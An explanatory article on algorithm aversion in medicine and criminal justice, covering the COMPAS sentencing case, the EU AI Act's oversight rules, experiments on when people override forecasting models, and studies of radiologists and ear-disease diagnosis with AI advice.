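# Algorithm aversion in medicine and criminal justice: when people override the tools that advise them

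## What algorithm aversion is and when an override does harm

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give an algorithm's advice less weight than its accuracy warrants. The name comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which uses "algorithm" for any evidence-based formula or rule that produces a forecast. The term therefore covers both a points table with five entries and a neural network that reads X-rays.

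In medicine and criminal justice, algorithms mostly advise the people who make the decisions. A program estimates the probability that a chest X-ray shows disease, and a radiologist writes the diagnosis. A bail tool rates how likely a defendant is to miss a court date, and a judge orders release or detention. Both are joint decisions. The advice may be a risk score, which is a number or category for how likely an outcome is, or a recommendation, which explicitly suggests an action and often follows from the score by a fixed rule. A person overrides the algorithm when their final decision differs from its recommendation.

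An override alone doesn't show aversion, because the algorithm may have been wrong. Rejecting correct advice is an error called under-reliance, while accepting wrong advice is called over-reliance, or automation bias among psychologists. The same doctor can make both errors, and most of the difficulty in studying overrides is working out how often each occurs.

### Why the final decision stays with a person

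Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis as the driver in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting and pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that rates a defendant's risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending from one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The judge mentioned the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record on supervision, in ruling out probation. Loomis appealed, arguing that he could not check the formula's accuracy because the company kept it secret, and that a score based on group data denied him an individualized sentence.

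In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence but limited how judges may use the COMPAS risk score. A judge may consider the score, but may not use it to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. It also may not be the determinative factor in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must name other factors that independently support the sentence. The justices reasoned that the score identifies groups of high-risk offenders rather than a particular high-risk person, that its accuracy was in doubt, and that a sentence serves purposes, such as retribution and deterrence, that a forecast of reoffending does not address. One concurring justice wanted a clearer limit, writing that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it.

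The sentencing judge had said afterwards that the sentence would have been the same without COMPAS, which helped to save it on appeal. If judges can best protect a sentence by saying that the score made no difference, they have little incentive to use the score to correct their own judgment.

European law creates a similar arrangement through product regulation. The EU's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text). The overseers must be able to "disregard, override or reverse" the output in any particular situation and to remain aware of automation bias. These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, including criminal proceedings, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products under EU safety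 law, such as medical devices.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) point out in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that automation bias is the only psychological bias the Act names, and that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act has no matching warning about rejecting good advice. Neither does *Loomis*, where the required cautions to judges all concern giving the score too much weight. Doctors have a further reason to make the final decision themselves, because malpractice law can hold them liable for the result. The rules in both fields guard against over-reliance, but whether over-reliance is the larger danger is an empirical question.

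### Formulas against experts

The case for heeding algorithms goes back at least to 1954, when the psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The book compared two ways of forecasting what a person will do, clinical prediction, in which an expert forms a judgment from the information, and statistical prediction, in which a formula combines the information in a fixed way. As Dietvorst and colleagues recount, Meehl reviewed 20 studies on topics from academic performance to parole violations and found that the formulas did better. Robyn Dawes later showed that even simple linear models beat experts at clinical diagnosis and at forecasting graduate students' success. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies on human health and behaviour and found the formulas about 10% more accurate on average. The experts did better far less often than the formulas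 did.

Meehl also described a case in which an expert should override the formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will go to the cinema tonight, but the psychologist knows that he has just broken his leg. The man will obviously stay at home, but the formula does not account for broken legs because they are too rare to have appeared in the data.

The broken leg is a clear case for an override because it is a plain fact, its effect on the outcome is beyond dispute, and the formula did not account for it. Much of what an expert notices in a real case lacks these features. A risk score may leave out a defendant's manner in court, but no one knows how much that manner bears on whether he will return, and a judge can easily treat it as being as decisive as a broken leg.

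Institutions that use risk scores allow such exceptions. In *Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court quoted the state's corrections department, which expects its staff to disagree with a tool like COMPAS in about 10% of cases because of circumstances "to which the assessment is not sensitive". The justices expected judges to use the same kind of discretion. The 10% figure does not show how often staff are right when they disagree with the tool.

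### People who watched a formula err

If formulas forecast better, people with money at stake should bet on them. Dietvorst and colleagues tested whether they do in five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people in a university laboratory played business school admissions officers. For each real past applicant, they saw eight facts, such as test scores and interview quality, and predicted the applicant's rank among classmates on a combined measure of grades, reputation and career success. The researchers had built a statistical model from the same data.

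The experiment varied what people saw before they chose between their own forecasts and a model's. Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned after each one how far off they had been. Others watched the model make 15 forecasts, with the same feedback. A third group did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then made a single choice about whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their pay for ten further applicants. Each forecast within five percentiles of the truth earned $1.

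The model was the better choice in every condition. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.53 with the real outcomes, compared with 0.16 for the participants' forecasts, and would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 from their own. Yet people who had seen the model perform were less likely to choose it than people who had not. Seeing their own errors had no comparable effect on their willingness to choose their own forecasts.

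The model's advantage on this task was modest, with human forecasts carrying only 15–29% more error, so the researchers tested a task where the gap was larger. Participants ranked US states by their number of departing airline passengers. The model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.92 with the truth, against 0.69 for the human forecasts, and human error was nearly twice as large. The effect appeared again among 410 people online and in a replication with 1,036. In another study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and another participant's. Those who had seen the model perform were again more reluctant to choose it, so pride in one's own judgment cannot fully explain the effect. Pride may contribute, since people seemed readier to bet on the model over a stranger's forecasts than over their own.

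Of the participants who saw both forecasters, 83% saw the model perform better. Among them, the aversion was still statistically significant in three of the four studies that varied what people saw, but not in the smaller airline study.

Watching the model forecast seems to have lowered people's confidence in it. In the first study, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 on a five-point scale in the control group and 2.49 among those who had watched it. Seeing the human forecasts hardly changed confidence in them, although both forecasters fell far short of expectations. In the larger airline study, participants with no experience of the task thought the model would place about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it placed 6. They expected to place about 17 themselves, and the human forecasters placed 2.

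Participants also rated people as better than the model at detecting exceptions when the cases were students, but not when they were states. They apparently believed that exceptions like Meehl's broken leg occur with students but not with airports.

These results may not fully carry over to a clinic or a courtroom. The participants had no training in the task, and they made one choice for a whole batch of cases, whereas a radiologist decides whether to follow advice on each image. Participants also could not adjust the model's forecast, an option that later experiments explored. The researchers acknowledge that seeing errors was only one of several influences, since many people still chose the model after seeing it err, and many rejected it without having seen it perform.

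### The same advice under another label

Other experiments keep the advice the same and change only its supposed source. Across six experiments in *Algorithm Appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that lay people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm than from a person. This is the reverse of what the older literature would suggest. The tasks included making a numerical estimate about a picture and forecasting romantic attraction and the popularity of songs.

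The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. The preference for algorithms weakened in the experiment where people chose between an algorithm's estimate and their own, which is close to the choice that Dietvorst and colleagues offered. Professionals who regularly make forecasts also relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and Logg and colleagues report that this hurt their accuracy. Doctors and judges are experts with views of their own, so the finding that people prefer algorithms is a poor guide to how they behave. Across many settings, people divide about equally when choosing between a human and an algorithm as decision-maker, according to *In Praise of Computation*.

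There is also a difference in what the experiments measure. Studies of advice often report the "weight on advice", meaning how far a person moves from a first guess towards the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 140 and settles on 110 has given the advice a weight of one quarter. What weight it deserved depends on the errors of both sides. If those errors are independent and neither side leans high or low, the most accurate blend gives the advice a weight of

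V(human) / (V(human) + V(algorithm)),

where V is the average squared error. An algorithm with half the human's average squared error deserves a weight of two thirds. A person might therefore give algorithms a weight of 0.4 and other people 0.3, and so count as an appreciator in a comparison of labels, while still giving the algorithm far too little. Aversion, as defined at the start, concerns the gap between 0.4 and two thirds.

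In the experiment on labels that comes closest to practice, *Do as AI say*, Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021) showed eight chest X-ray cases to 138 radiologists and 127 doctors from internal and emergency medicine. Each case came with a diagnosis written by human experts, but half the doctors read that this advice came from an AI system and half that it came from an experienced radiologist. Each doctor received correct advice in six cases and wrong advice in two.

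In a study by Gaube and colleagues, radiologists rated advice as worse when it carried the AI label, while the other doctors showed no clear difference. The label had no significant effect on the accuracy of either group's final diagnoses, so any dislike of AI advice showed in the radiologists' ratings but not in their accuracy. The diagnoses depended instead on whether the advice was right. About 28% of the radiologists and 42% of the other doctors got the diagnosis wrong every time the advice was wrong, regardless of its label. Participants may have been careless because they were judging eight cases on a web page, with no patient to treat. Even so, the study gives good reason to distrust surveys that predict how doctors will use AI from how they say they feel about it.

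Distaste for an algorithm can also slow people's decisions. In *Modeling the cognitive processes of accepting clinical decision support*, van Maanen, Bachmann and colleagues (2025) asked 46 lay people to accept or reject advice about bone fractures on X-rays. They agreed with "AI" and "human" advice equally often but took about 90 milliseconds longer to respond to the "AI" advice. A statistical model of their response times suggested that the delay came from greater caution, as people seemed to need more evidence before they answered.

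### Counting what overrides cost

Ratings and response times do not show whether anyone made a worse decision. To find that out, researchers have to examine disagreement cases, in which the human's own judgment differs from the algorithm's advice, because only then can the advice change the decision. Marwaha, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Paradox of Dissonant Predictions* that an algorithm that outperforms physicians must sometimes contradict them, and that physicians do not know how to use advice that contradicts their own judgment.

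With a yes-or-no decision the accounting is simple, because when two parties disagree one of them is right. Let n be the number of overrides and q the share of them in which the algorithm was right. Each of those nq overrides turns a correct decision into an error. Each of the other n(1 − q) turns an error into a correct decision. The net loss is the difference:

net loss = nq − n(1 − q) = n × (2q − 1).

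Overriding did harm if the algorithm was right in more than half of the overridden cases, and did good if it was right in fewer than half.

The effect of overriding an algorithm depends heavily on which cases people override. Suppose a doctor and an algorithm each judge the same 1,000 cases. They disagree in 200, and the algorithm is right in 140 of those. They agree in the other 800 and are right in 760.

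| What the doctor does in the 200 disagreement cases | Correct out of 200 | Accuracy over all 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows the algorithm | 140 | 90.0% |
| Never follows it | 60 | 82.0% |
| Overrides 90 cases, 50 of them rightly | 150 | 91.0% |
| Overrides 90 cases at random | about 104 | about 86.4% |

In the third row, the algorithm was right in 40 of the 90 overridden cases, so q is 0.44 and the net loss is −10, meaning ten more correct decisions than if people had always followed the algorithm. In the fourth row, q is 0.7, the same as in the disagreement cases as a whole, and the net loss is 36. The override rate is 45% in both rows, so a hospital can't show whether its doctors should reject an algorithm by reporting only how often they do.

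The successful doctor in the third row still rejects right advice 40 times and accepts wrong advice 10 times. She does well because the algorithm is wrong in most of the cases where she overrides it.

The formula treats all errors as equally bad, but in medicine and law they seldom are. If C is the harm done by rejecting right advice and B is the harm avoided by rejecting wrong advice, the net loss becomes n × (qC − (1 − q)B), and overriding breaks even when q equals B/(B + C). Suppose a doctor orders a scan although the algorithm found nothing. If a missed disease is nine times as bad as a needless scan, B is nine times C, and such overrides do net harm only when more than nine in ten are wrong.

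### Other reasons to override

Aversion is one of several causes of overriding, and the others call for different remedies. The most obvious other cause is private information, meaning facts that the human can see and the algorithm cannot, as in the broken leg example. If those facts are as informative as the person believes, q will be below one half. If the person only imagines having such information, q will be above one half, though the person may feel just as sure.

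A person may also be weighing more than the tool predicts. COMPAS forecasts reoffending, while a judge must also consider what the offender deserves. Suppose a judge gives probation to a man with a high score because his offence was minor, and he reoffends. By the count above, the tool was right and the override did harm, but the judge may have known the risk and thought prison unjust. The test assumes that the person is judging only what the tool predicts. Laux and Ruschemeier see a related obstacle to enforcing Article 14, because proving automation bias requires knowing what the unbiased decision would have been, and for many decisions nobody knows that.

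*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (Lee, Alvero and colleagues, 2026) reports a field experiment with 19,545 applications to a selective US university. Admissions officers saw a score from one of two equally good models, chosen at random. The two models put over 70% of applicants in different tenths of the ranking, yet a more favourable score did not meaningfully raise an applicant's chance of admission. The officers may have given the difference between the scores about the weight it deserved, even though their behaviour looks like aversion. The difference came only from which model was used, and the officers were putting together a class to meet several goals.

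Sometimes the tool is not accurate enough. The Wisconsin Supreme Court reviewed mixed evidence on COMPAS. A New York study found its accuracy satisfactory. A 2007 report for California found no sound evidence that it predicted reoffending among the state's inmates, and a later Californian study found that its general scale met the conventional standard but its violence scale did not. Wisconsin had not yet tested it on its own population. Given this evidence, a judge who gave the score little weight in 2016 was not obviously making a mistake.

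Accuracy can also mislead when what a tool looks for is rare. Suppose that 100 patients in 10,000 have a dangerous infection. A warning system flags 90 of them, along with 5% of the 9,900 healthy patients, which adds 495 false positives. The system's positive predictive value, the share of flagged cases that are real, is 90 out of 585, or about 15%. A doctor who dismisses every flag will be right about 85% of the time, but 90 sick patients will get no benefit from the warning. By the weighted version of the test, dismissing every flag does net harm if overlooking an infection is more than five and a half times as bad as a needless work-up. Overlooking a fatal infection surely is, but because most flags are false, the system seems unreliable to the doctor.

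A doctor who closes a warning unread because she is short of time has formed no view of the algorithm. She overrides right and wrong advice alike, as in the last row of the table, and does as much harm as she would by overriding at random. Persuading her that the algorithm is accurate would do little good, but showing her fewer warnings might help.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The test requires q, which often can't be measured. To know whether the algorithm was right in an overridden case, we have to know what would have happened, and the decision itself can prevent anyone from finding out. Outcomes are visible only for people whom the decision-maker treated in one way, which researchers call the selective labels problem.

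Suppose a bail tool recommends release for 100 defendants, and a judge releases 70 and detains 30. Of the 70 released, seven miss their court date, a rate of 10%. The 30 detentions are the overrides. Those defendants had no opportunity to miss court, so the records contain no outcome for them.

The court's records on the 70 don't show whether the judge ignored good advice or saw broken legs, because they would be the same however many of the 30 would have come back. If the 10% rate also applies to the 30, 27 of them would have come back, q is 0.9, and her overrides produced a net loss of 24 correct decisions. But she did not pick the 30 at random. Perhaps she detained those who had told a police officer that they meant to leave the state, a fact absent from the score. If 60% of them would have fled, q is 0.4 and her overrides produced a net gain of six.

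Overrides in the other direction are easier to score. When the tool recommends detention and the judge releases the defendant, the court learns whether he returns. But a study that counted only these cases would miss every harsh override, in which the judge detains someone the tool would have released. The tool is limited in a similar way. Its designers can fit it only to defendants whom some judge released, so its forecasts are least reliable for the sort of person judges usually detain.

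Hospitals find it hard to judge an override when the decision is whether to test. If a doctor dismisses a tool's warning and sends the patient home without a scan, there is no result to show whether the warning was correct. The patient may return a week later in a worse state, go to another hospital, or recover from something nobody diagnosed.

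## Chest X-rays: radiologists who were shown an AI's probabilities

When outcomes are missing, researchers can ask independent experts to judge every case, whatever the participants decide. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, used this method in a study of 227 professional radiologists, with the records of 324 past patients from Stanford's hospital system. They also varied whether the radiologists saw the AI's advice and the patient's history, so they could measure what each added.

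### Four views of the same patient

The experiment had four conditions. Radiologists saw a chest X-ray either alone or with the AI's predictions, the patient's clinical history, or both. The AI was CheXpert, a neural network that Stanford researchers trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It estimates the probability of each of several findings from the image alone. The clinical history could include the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results, and the radiologists knew that the AI did not have it.

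For each finding, the radiologists set a slider to the probability that it was present and then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and cardiomediastinal abnormality (which concerns the heart and the middle of the chest). The study measures how far the radiologists' probabilities moved towards the AI's and whether that brought them closer to the right answer. It doesn't count overrides, because the AI gave no recommendation that the radiologists could override.

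The radiologists worked in three groups. In the largest, 159 radiologists each read X-rays from 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient's X-rays twice. Another 33 read X-rays from the same 60 patients in all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings so that they would forget the earlier ones. The last 35 read X-rays from 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The repeated readings record how one radiologist's opinion of one patient changed when the AI's prediction appeared.

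Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's past performance, looked at its predictions for 50 example X-rays and had to answer questions correctly. Most worked for companies that read scans remotely for hospitals, and the researchers paid those companies between $7.50 and $13 a patient. Some could also win a $120 bonus, and their chances improved the closer their probabilities came to the experts' opinion. The bonus made no significant difference to their accuracy.

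The experts were five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai in New York, each with at least ten years' experience. They read all 324 cases with access to the patients' histories, and a finding counted as present if the average of their probability estimates was above 50%. "Accuracy" therefore means agreement with this panel, which can be wrong. A better standard would be hard to find, because many chest conditions have no definitive test and the selective labels problem affects the tests that do exist.

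### Good advice, but no better diagnoses

Judged against the panel, the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Its AUC was 0.85, meaning that it would give a randomly chosen patient with the finding a higher probability than a randomly chosen patient without it 85% of the time. Statistically combining the AI's prediction with a radiologist's own probability produced an AUC of 0.88. So most of the radiologists would have agreed with the panel more often if they had copied the AI, and could have done better still if they had combined its prediction well with their own.

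Seeing the AI's predictions shrank the average gap between the radiologists' probabilities and the AI's by about 18%, but the radiologists came no closer to the panel's verdict. With the image alone, their probabilities were on average 0.226 away from that verdict, scored as zero or one. Seeing the AI's predictions increased that distance by an estimated 0.003, well within the margin of error, and readings took about 4% longer. The clinical history reduced the distance by 4%.

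The average effect was flat because gains in some cases cancelled out losses in others. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' judgments when it was confident that a finding was absent, but worsened them when the predicted probability was in the middle of the range. Radiologists who were unsure on their own did better with the advice, while those already confident that nothing was there did worse. An ideal reasoner would never do worse on average with extra information, because she could ignore it, so the losses mean that the radiologists were misusing the predictions.

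Some of these results depend on who defines the right answer. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the panel with the average opinion of the other participants, the AI beat only 43–48% of the radiologists. The benefit of the clinical history vanished when that average came from participants who had seen only the X-ray, which suggests that the benefit partly reflects the panel's own access to the history. The finding on AI advice holds up better. Across six alternative scoring methods, the estimated effect of the predictions alone ranged from a 3% improvement to a 9% deterioration, far short of what the AI's accuracy would lead one to hope for. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, reanalysed the same radiologists' assessments of 15 findings and counted only whether each probability fell on the correct side of 50%. By that coarser measure, accuracy rose from 90.09% without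 the AI to 90.61% with it.

### How an opinion should change

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, the researchers compared them with an ideal reasoner who follows Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a probability on new evidence. The rule is simplest to state in odds. A probability of 20% is odds of 1 to 4, meaning one case with the disease for every four without it.

The ideal radiologist starts from the odds that her own reading supports. She then asks how much more often the AI would give this prediction if the patient had the disease than if the patient did not, considering only patients who look to her like this one. The answer is called a likelihood ratio, and she multiplies her odds by it. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into a sum, and the model allows each part of the sum to have its own weight:

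log(final odds) = d × log(own odds) + b × log(likelihood ratio).

For the ideal reasoner b and d are both 1. The model then allows for two departures from the ideal.

One error is to give the AI too little weight relative to the radiologist's own reading, so that b is smaller than d, which Agarwal and colleagues call automation neglect. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of disease at 20%, or odds of 1 to 4, and the AI then makes a high prediction. Among patients who look like this one, such a prediction is 16 times as common in the sick as in the healthy. The correct final odds are therefore 16 to 4, a probability of 80%. If the radiologist gives the AI a weight of one quarter, she multiplies her odds by the fourth root of 16, which is 2, and ends at 2 to 4, or 33%. If she recommends follow-up only above 50%, she won't recommend it for this patient, who probably has the disease.

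This mistake wastes good advice, but it cannot make her worse off than she was without the AI. Her opinion moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any advice that changes her decision would also have changed the ideal reasoner's. The researchers prove that this holds for every combination of readings, provided she weighs her own reading correctly.

The other mistake is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of one's own reading when both come from the same image. This is called signal dependence neglect, and its best-known form is correlation neglect, in which people count shared evidence twice. Suppose 20% of patients have the disease and a radiologist sees a shadow that is four times as common in patients with the disease as in those without it. The shadow raises the odds of disease from 1:4 to 1:1, a probability of 50%. The AI's prediction is based only on the same shadow,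 so a high prediction is also four times as common in patients with the disease. Because she has already counted the shadow, the probability should stay at 50%. If she treats the AI as an independent second opinion, she multiplies the odds by four again and gets 80%.

Ignoring overlap can also move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have an opacity, about the rate in the experiment, and the AI gives this patient a 30% chance. If nothing else is known about the patient, that prediction raises the odds of an opacity by a factor of 2.4. But the radiologist has seen a dense patch and already believes the chance is 60%. When a patch is this obvious, the AI usually gives a much higher number if the opacity is real, so a prediction of 30% might be half as common among patients who have an opacity as among those who don't. She should therefore lower her estimate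 to 43%, but if she ignores the overlap, she will raise it to 78%.

In the experiment, when the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, radiologists on average raised their probability estimates, while an ideal reasoner would have lowered them.

### What the radiologists appear to have done

To fit the model, the researchers had to estimate what the ideal reasoner would have believed in each case. They did this by training a machine-learning model to predict the panel's verdict from the AI's predictions and the radiologist's own unaided probabilities. They then checked which version of the formula best matched the opinions that the 68 radiologists with repeated readings gave after seeing the AI's predictions.

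The version in which radiologists ignore the overlap fit much better, with a misfit score of 3.25, against 29 or more for the versions in which they allow for it. In that version, the radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the AI's evidence and 0.88 to their own reading. They seem to have both ignored the overlap and given the AI's evidence too little weight.

The evidence that radiologists underweight the AI's advice is weaker than the evidence that they ignore its overlap with their own reading. When the researchers first corrected the radiologists' own probabilities for over- and underconfidence, the estimated weights were nearly equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologists' own reading. The model that ignores the overlap still fitted best. Radiologists also lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, which does not fit the alternative explanation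 that fear of being sued makes them willing to raise a probability on the AI's advice but never to lower one.

The researchers also grouped the cases by what would happen to someone who ignored the overlap. A negative number in the table means the AI's predictions brought opinions closer to the panel's verdict.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of cases | Actual change in distance from the panel | Change for an ideal reasoner |
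|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion moves the right way, but no further than it should | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
| Opinion moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Opinion moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The radiologists' actual changes, weighted by their shares of cases, add up to almost zero. The ideal reasoner's changes would add up to about −0.08, roughly a third of the radiologists' starting distance.

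### When more trust does harm

If a hospital learned that its radiologists gave an accurate AI only a quarter of the weight it deserved, persuading them to trust it more might not help as much as the hospital hoped. In both examples above, a radiologist who gives the AI full weight arrives at an estimate of 80%, but that estimate is correct in only one of them.

| What the AI's prediction reflects | Correct answer | Quarter weight on the AI | Full weight on the AI |
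|---|---|---|---|
| Something the radiologist missed | 80% | 33% | 80% |
| The shadow she already counted | 50% | 59% | 80% |

Low trust hurts a radiologist's accuracy a lot when the AI has noticed something she hasn't, and protects it when the AI has not. A campaign to raise trust would raise it in both situations, because she cannot tell from a probability alone how much of the AI's evidence repeats her own. The formula given earlier for the best blend of two forecasts assumed independent errors, but two readers of the same image seldom make independent errors.

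Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, work out when double-counting outweighs the value of the advice. In their model the human and the AI each hold a set of clues about an unknown quantity, and λ is the share of the AI's clues that the human already has. The human treats all of them as new. Let P be the precision of what anyone would know beforehand, H the precision of the human's clues and A that of the AI's, where precision means one divided by the variance of the error. The assisted human's average squared error is then

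1/T + 2λA/T², where T = P + H + A.

The first term is the error she would have if every clue from the AI were new to her. The second is the penalty for overlap, which grows with λ.

In this example, P and H are both 1, so the human alone has an error of 0.50, and 70% of the AI's clues overlap with hers. If the AI is half as precise as she is, its advice raises her error to 0.51, although perfect use of the advice would lower it to 0.49. The advice begins to help once the AI is 0.8 times as precise as she is. Once it is about 1.06 times as precise, the AI alone does better than she does with its help. The two do best together only between these levels, and this range disappears if the overlap exceeds 75%. If the overlap is below 50%, even a weak AI helps her.

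This version assumes that she trusts the AI fully. *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by several of the same researchers, adds trust to the model. For yes-or-no decisions by someone who ignores the overlap entirely, a weak AI does harm only if the overlap exceeds 1 − t/2, where t is the weight she gives its evidence. That threshold is 50% at full weight and 87.5% at a quarter of full weight. But when she trusts the AI less, a strong AI working alone outperforms the pair sooner, because she wastes more of its information.

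Kong and colleagues tested the idea on data from online workers who answered multiple-choice questions alone and then with a language model. The workers gave the AI's evidence about 29% of the ideal weight. The researchers simulated a rule that chose the answer more likely to be right when worker and AI disagreed. The rule would have raised accuracy from 85.1% to 87.7% with the stronger model, GPT-4o. It would have lowered accuracy by 1.4 points with the weaker Llama-3.1-8b, apparently because the workers could read the model's reasoning, which the rule did not use. The estimated overlap was only 7% for GPT-4o and 13% for Llama, so the test provides little evidence about the danger of double-counting when a human and an AI study the same picture.

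### Giving the whole case to one side

If radiologists combine the AI's predictions with their own readings so badly, a hospital might do better to use the AI's prediction to decide whether each case goes to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who sees the prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated which option would cost least for each prediction. They valued a radiologist's time at $10 a case and treated a false alarm as half as bad as a missed finding, which was the median trade-off implied by the radiologists' own follow-up decisions.

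For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than $100. As that cost rises, radiologists should decide more of the cases, up to 51%, and most of those without seeing the AI's prediction. This follows from the earlier results. When the AI is confident that a finding is absent, its prediction helps radiologists, but the AI does even better alone and takes none of their time. When it is unsure, radiologists do better than the AI, and they do best without seeing its prediction. The researchers conclude that most cases should go to either a radiologist or the AI, not both.

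That conclusion depends on how radiologists use advice now. If they were ideal reasoners, many more cases would go to a radiologist with the AI's help under the same calculation, and only 21% would go to the AI alone when a missed finding costs $10,000. Teaching radiologists to allow for the overlap between the AI's information and their own would strengthen the case for joint decisions.

There are also practical objections to letting the AI decide some cases alone. The calculation handles one finding at a time, but a real X-ray may show several, and the AI's probabilities may be close to certain for one and uncertain for another. Radiologists who receive only the cases on which the AI was uncertain may guess this and read them differently. US regulators have mostly approved such tools as support for a doctor, so letting an AI decide alone would also require legal change. The argument for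 doing so also depends on using the Mount Sinai panel as the standard for accuracy. If the participants' shared opinion is the better standard, the AI is only about as accurate as a typical radiologist, and giving it whole cases is less attractive.

### One tool and little time to learn

CheXpert dates from 2019 and showed the radiologists a list of probabilities, with no explanation and no mark on the image. A tool that pointed to what it had found might help radiologists see whether they had already taken that evidence into account, but this experiment did not test that. According to the theory of Amin and colleagues, a more accurate tool would favour letting the AI decide alone, unless people also got better at using its advice.

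The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays for Stanford, so the artificial setting does not appear to have made them careless. Still, no patient depended on their answers, and nobody could sue them for a mistake.

A more serious concern is that the radiologists had only a short time with the AI, and fifty examples are few for learning when it was repeating evidence they already had. With the AI's help, 48% of the radiologists improved on average. Martin found larger gains among those who were less accurate on their own and, at a given level of accuracy, among those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely. Radiologists whose confidence matched their accuracy one standard deviation better than average gained about half a percentage point more. This association does not establish that training people to judge their own accuracy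 would make them better users of AI.

Radiologists' behaviour does change with longer experience of an AI. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed 389 radiologists in a US hospital system that introduced an AI to detect blood clots in the lungs. The records cover 117,063 scans, some from before the AI was introduced. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged in its first year and 12% by the second, after which the rate levelled off. They may have learned that the flags were usually right, or they may have stopped checking them carefully. It is impossible to tell which from the records, because no panel reread the scans.

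Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these later scans, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot. This is only weak evidence that the first diagnosis was wrong, because treatment may have cleared the clot. Patient deaths stayed roughly level after the AI was introduced, which gives no sign of serious harm but is too blunt a measure to detect a modest change in accuracy. After five years of using the AI, some radiologists still rejected half of the clots it flagged, while others accepted nearly all of them.

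## Ear disease, endoscopy and breast screening: what happens when doctor and AI disagree

A test on stored images can record a doctor's own opinion, the AI's advice and the correct diagnosis, which rarely appear together in hospital files. *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports such a test with three otology professors, five senior residents and five junior residents.

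### Disagreements about the eardrum

Each doctor classified 100 endoscope images of eardrums as chronic otitis media (here, a visible hole in the eardrum), otitis media with effusion (fluid behind the eardrum) or neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same images in a new order, this time with a neural network's answer. The network gave only a category, with no probability and no mark on the image. It was right on 95 of the 100.

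The doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's in 499 of the 1,300 assessments. Doctors accepted the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these and were right in 379. They rejected it in the other 104 and were right in 33.

In the remaining 71 of the 104 rejected cases, the AI was right in 64 to 69, and doctor and AI were both wrong in the other 2 to 7. Both can be wrong because there were three possible diagnoses. These ranges can be worked out from the published counts. Thirteen doctors each saw five images with wrong AI advice, which makes 65 assessments. They accepted the wrong advice in 16 and correctly rejected it in 33, which leaves 16. The other totals imply that in 9 to 14 of those 16, the doctor's first diagnosis had matched the AI's mistake, so only 2 to 7 were rejections in which both were wrong.

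Subtracting the 33 rejections in which the doctor was right leaves a net loss of 31 to 36 correct diagnoses. The loss varied widely between the groups.

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without the AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% |
| Disagreements with the AI | 76 | 187 | 236 |
| Rejections of its advice | 26 (34%) | 30 (16%) | 48 (20%) |
| Doctor right after rejecting | 11 | 14 | 8 |
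| AI right in the rejected cases | 13–14 | 10–16 | 34–40 |
| Accuracy with the AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% |

The professors rejected advice almost twice as often as the residents did, yet lost only two or three correct diagnoses by doing so. The senior residents gained about as many correct diagnoses as they lost by rejecting advice. Nearly all the harm came from rejections by the junior residents, who were the least able to tell when the AI was wrong. The professors also had somewhat more reason to doubt the AI, which was right in about 81% of its disagreements with them, compared with more than 90% of those with the junior residents. But with only three professors and 26 rejections, a few different answers would change these results.

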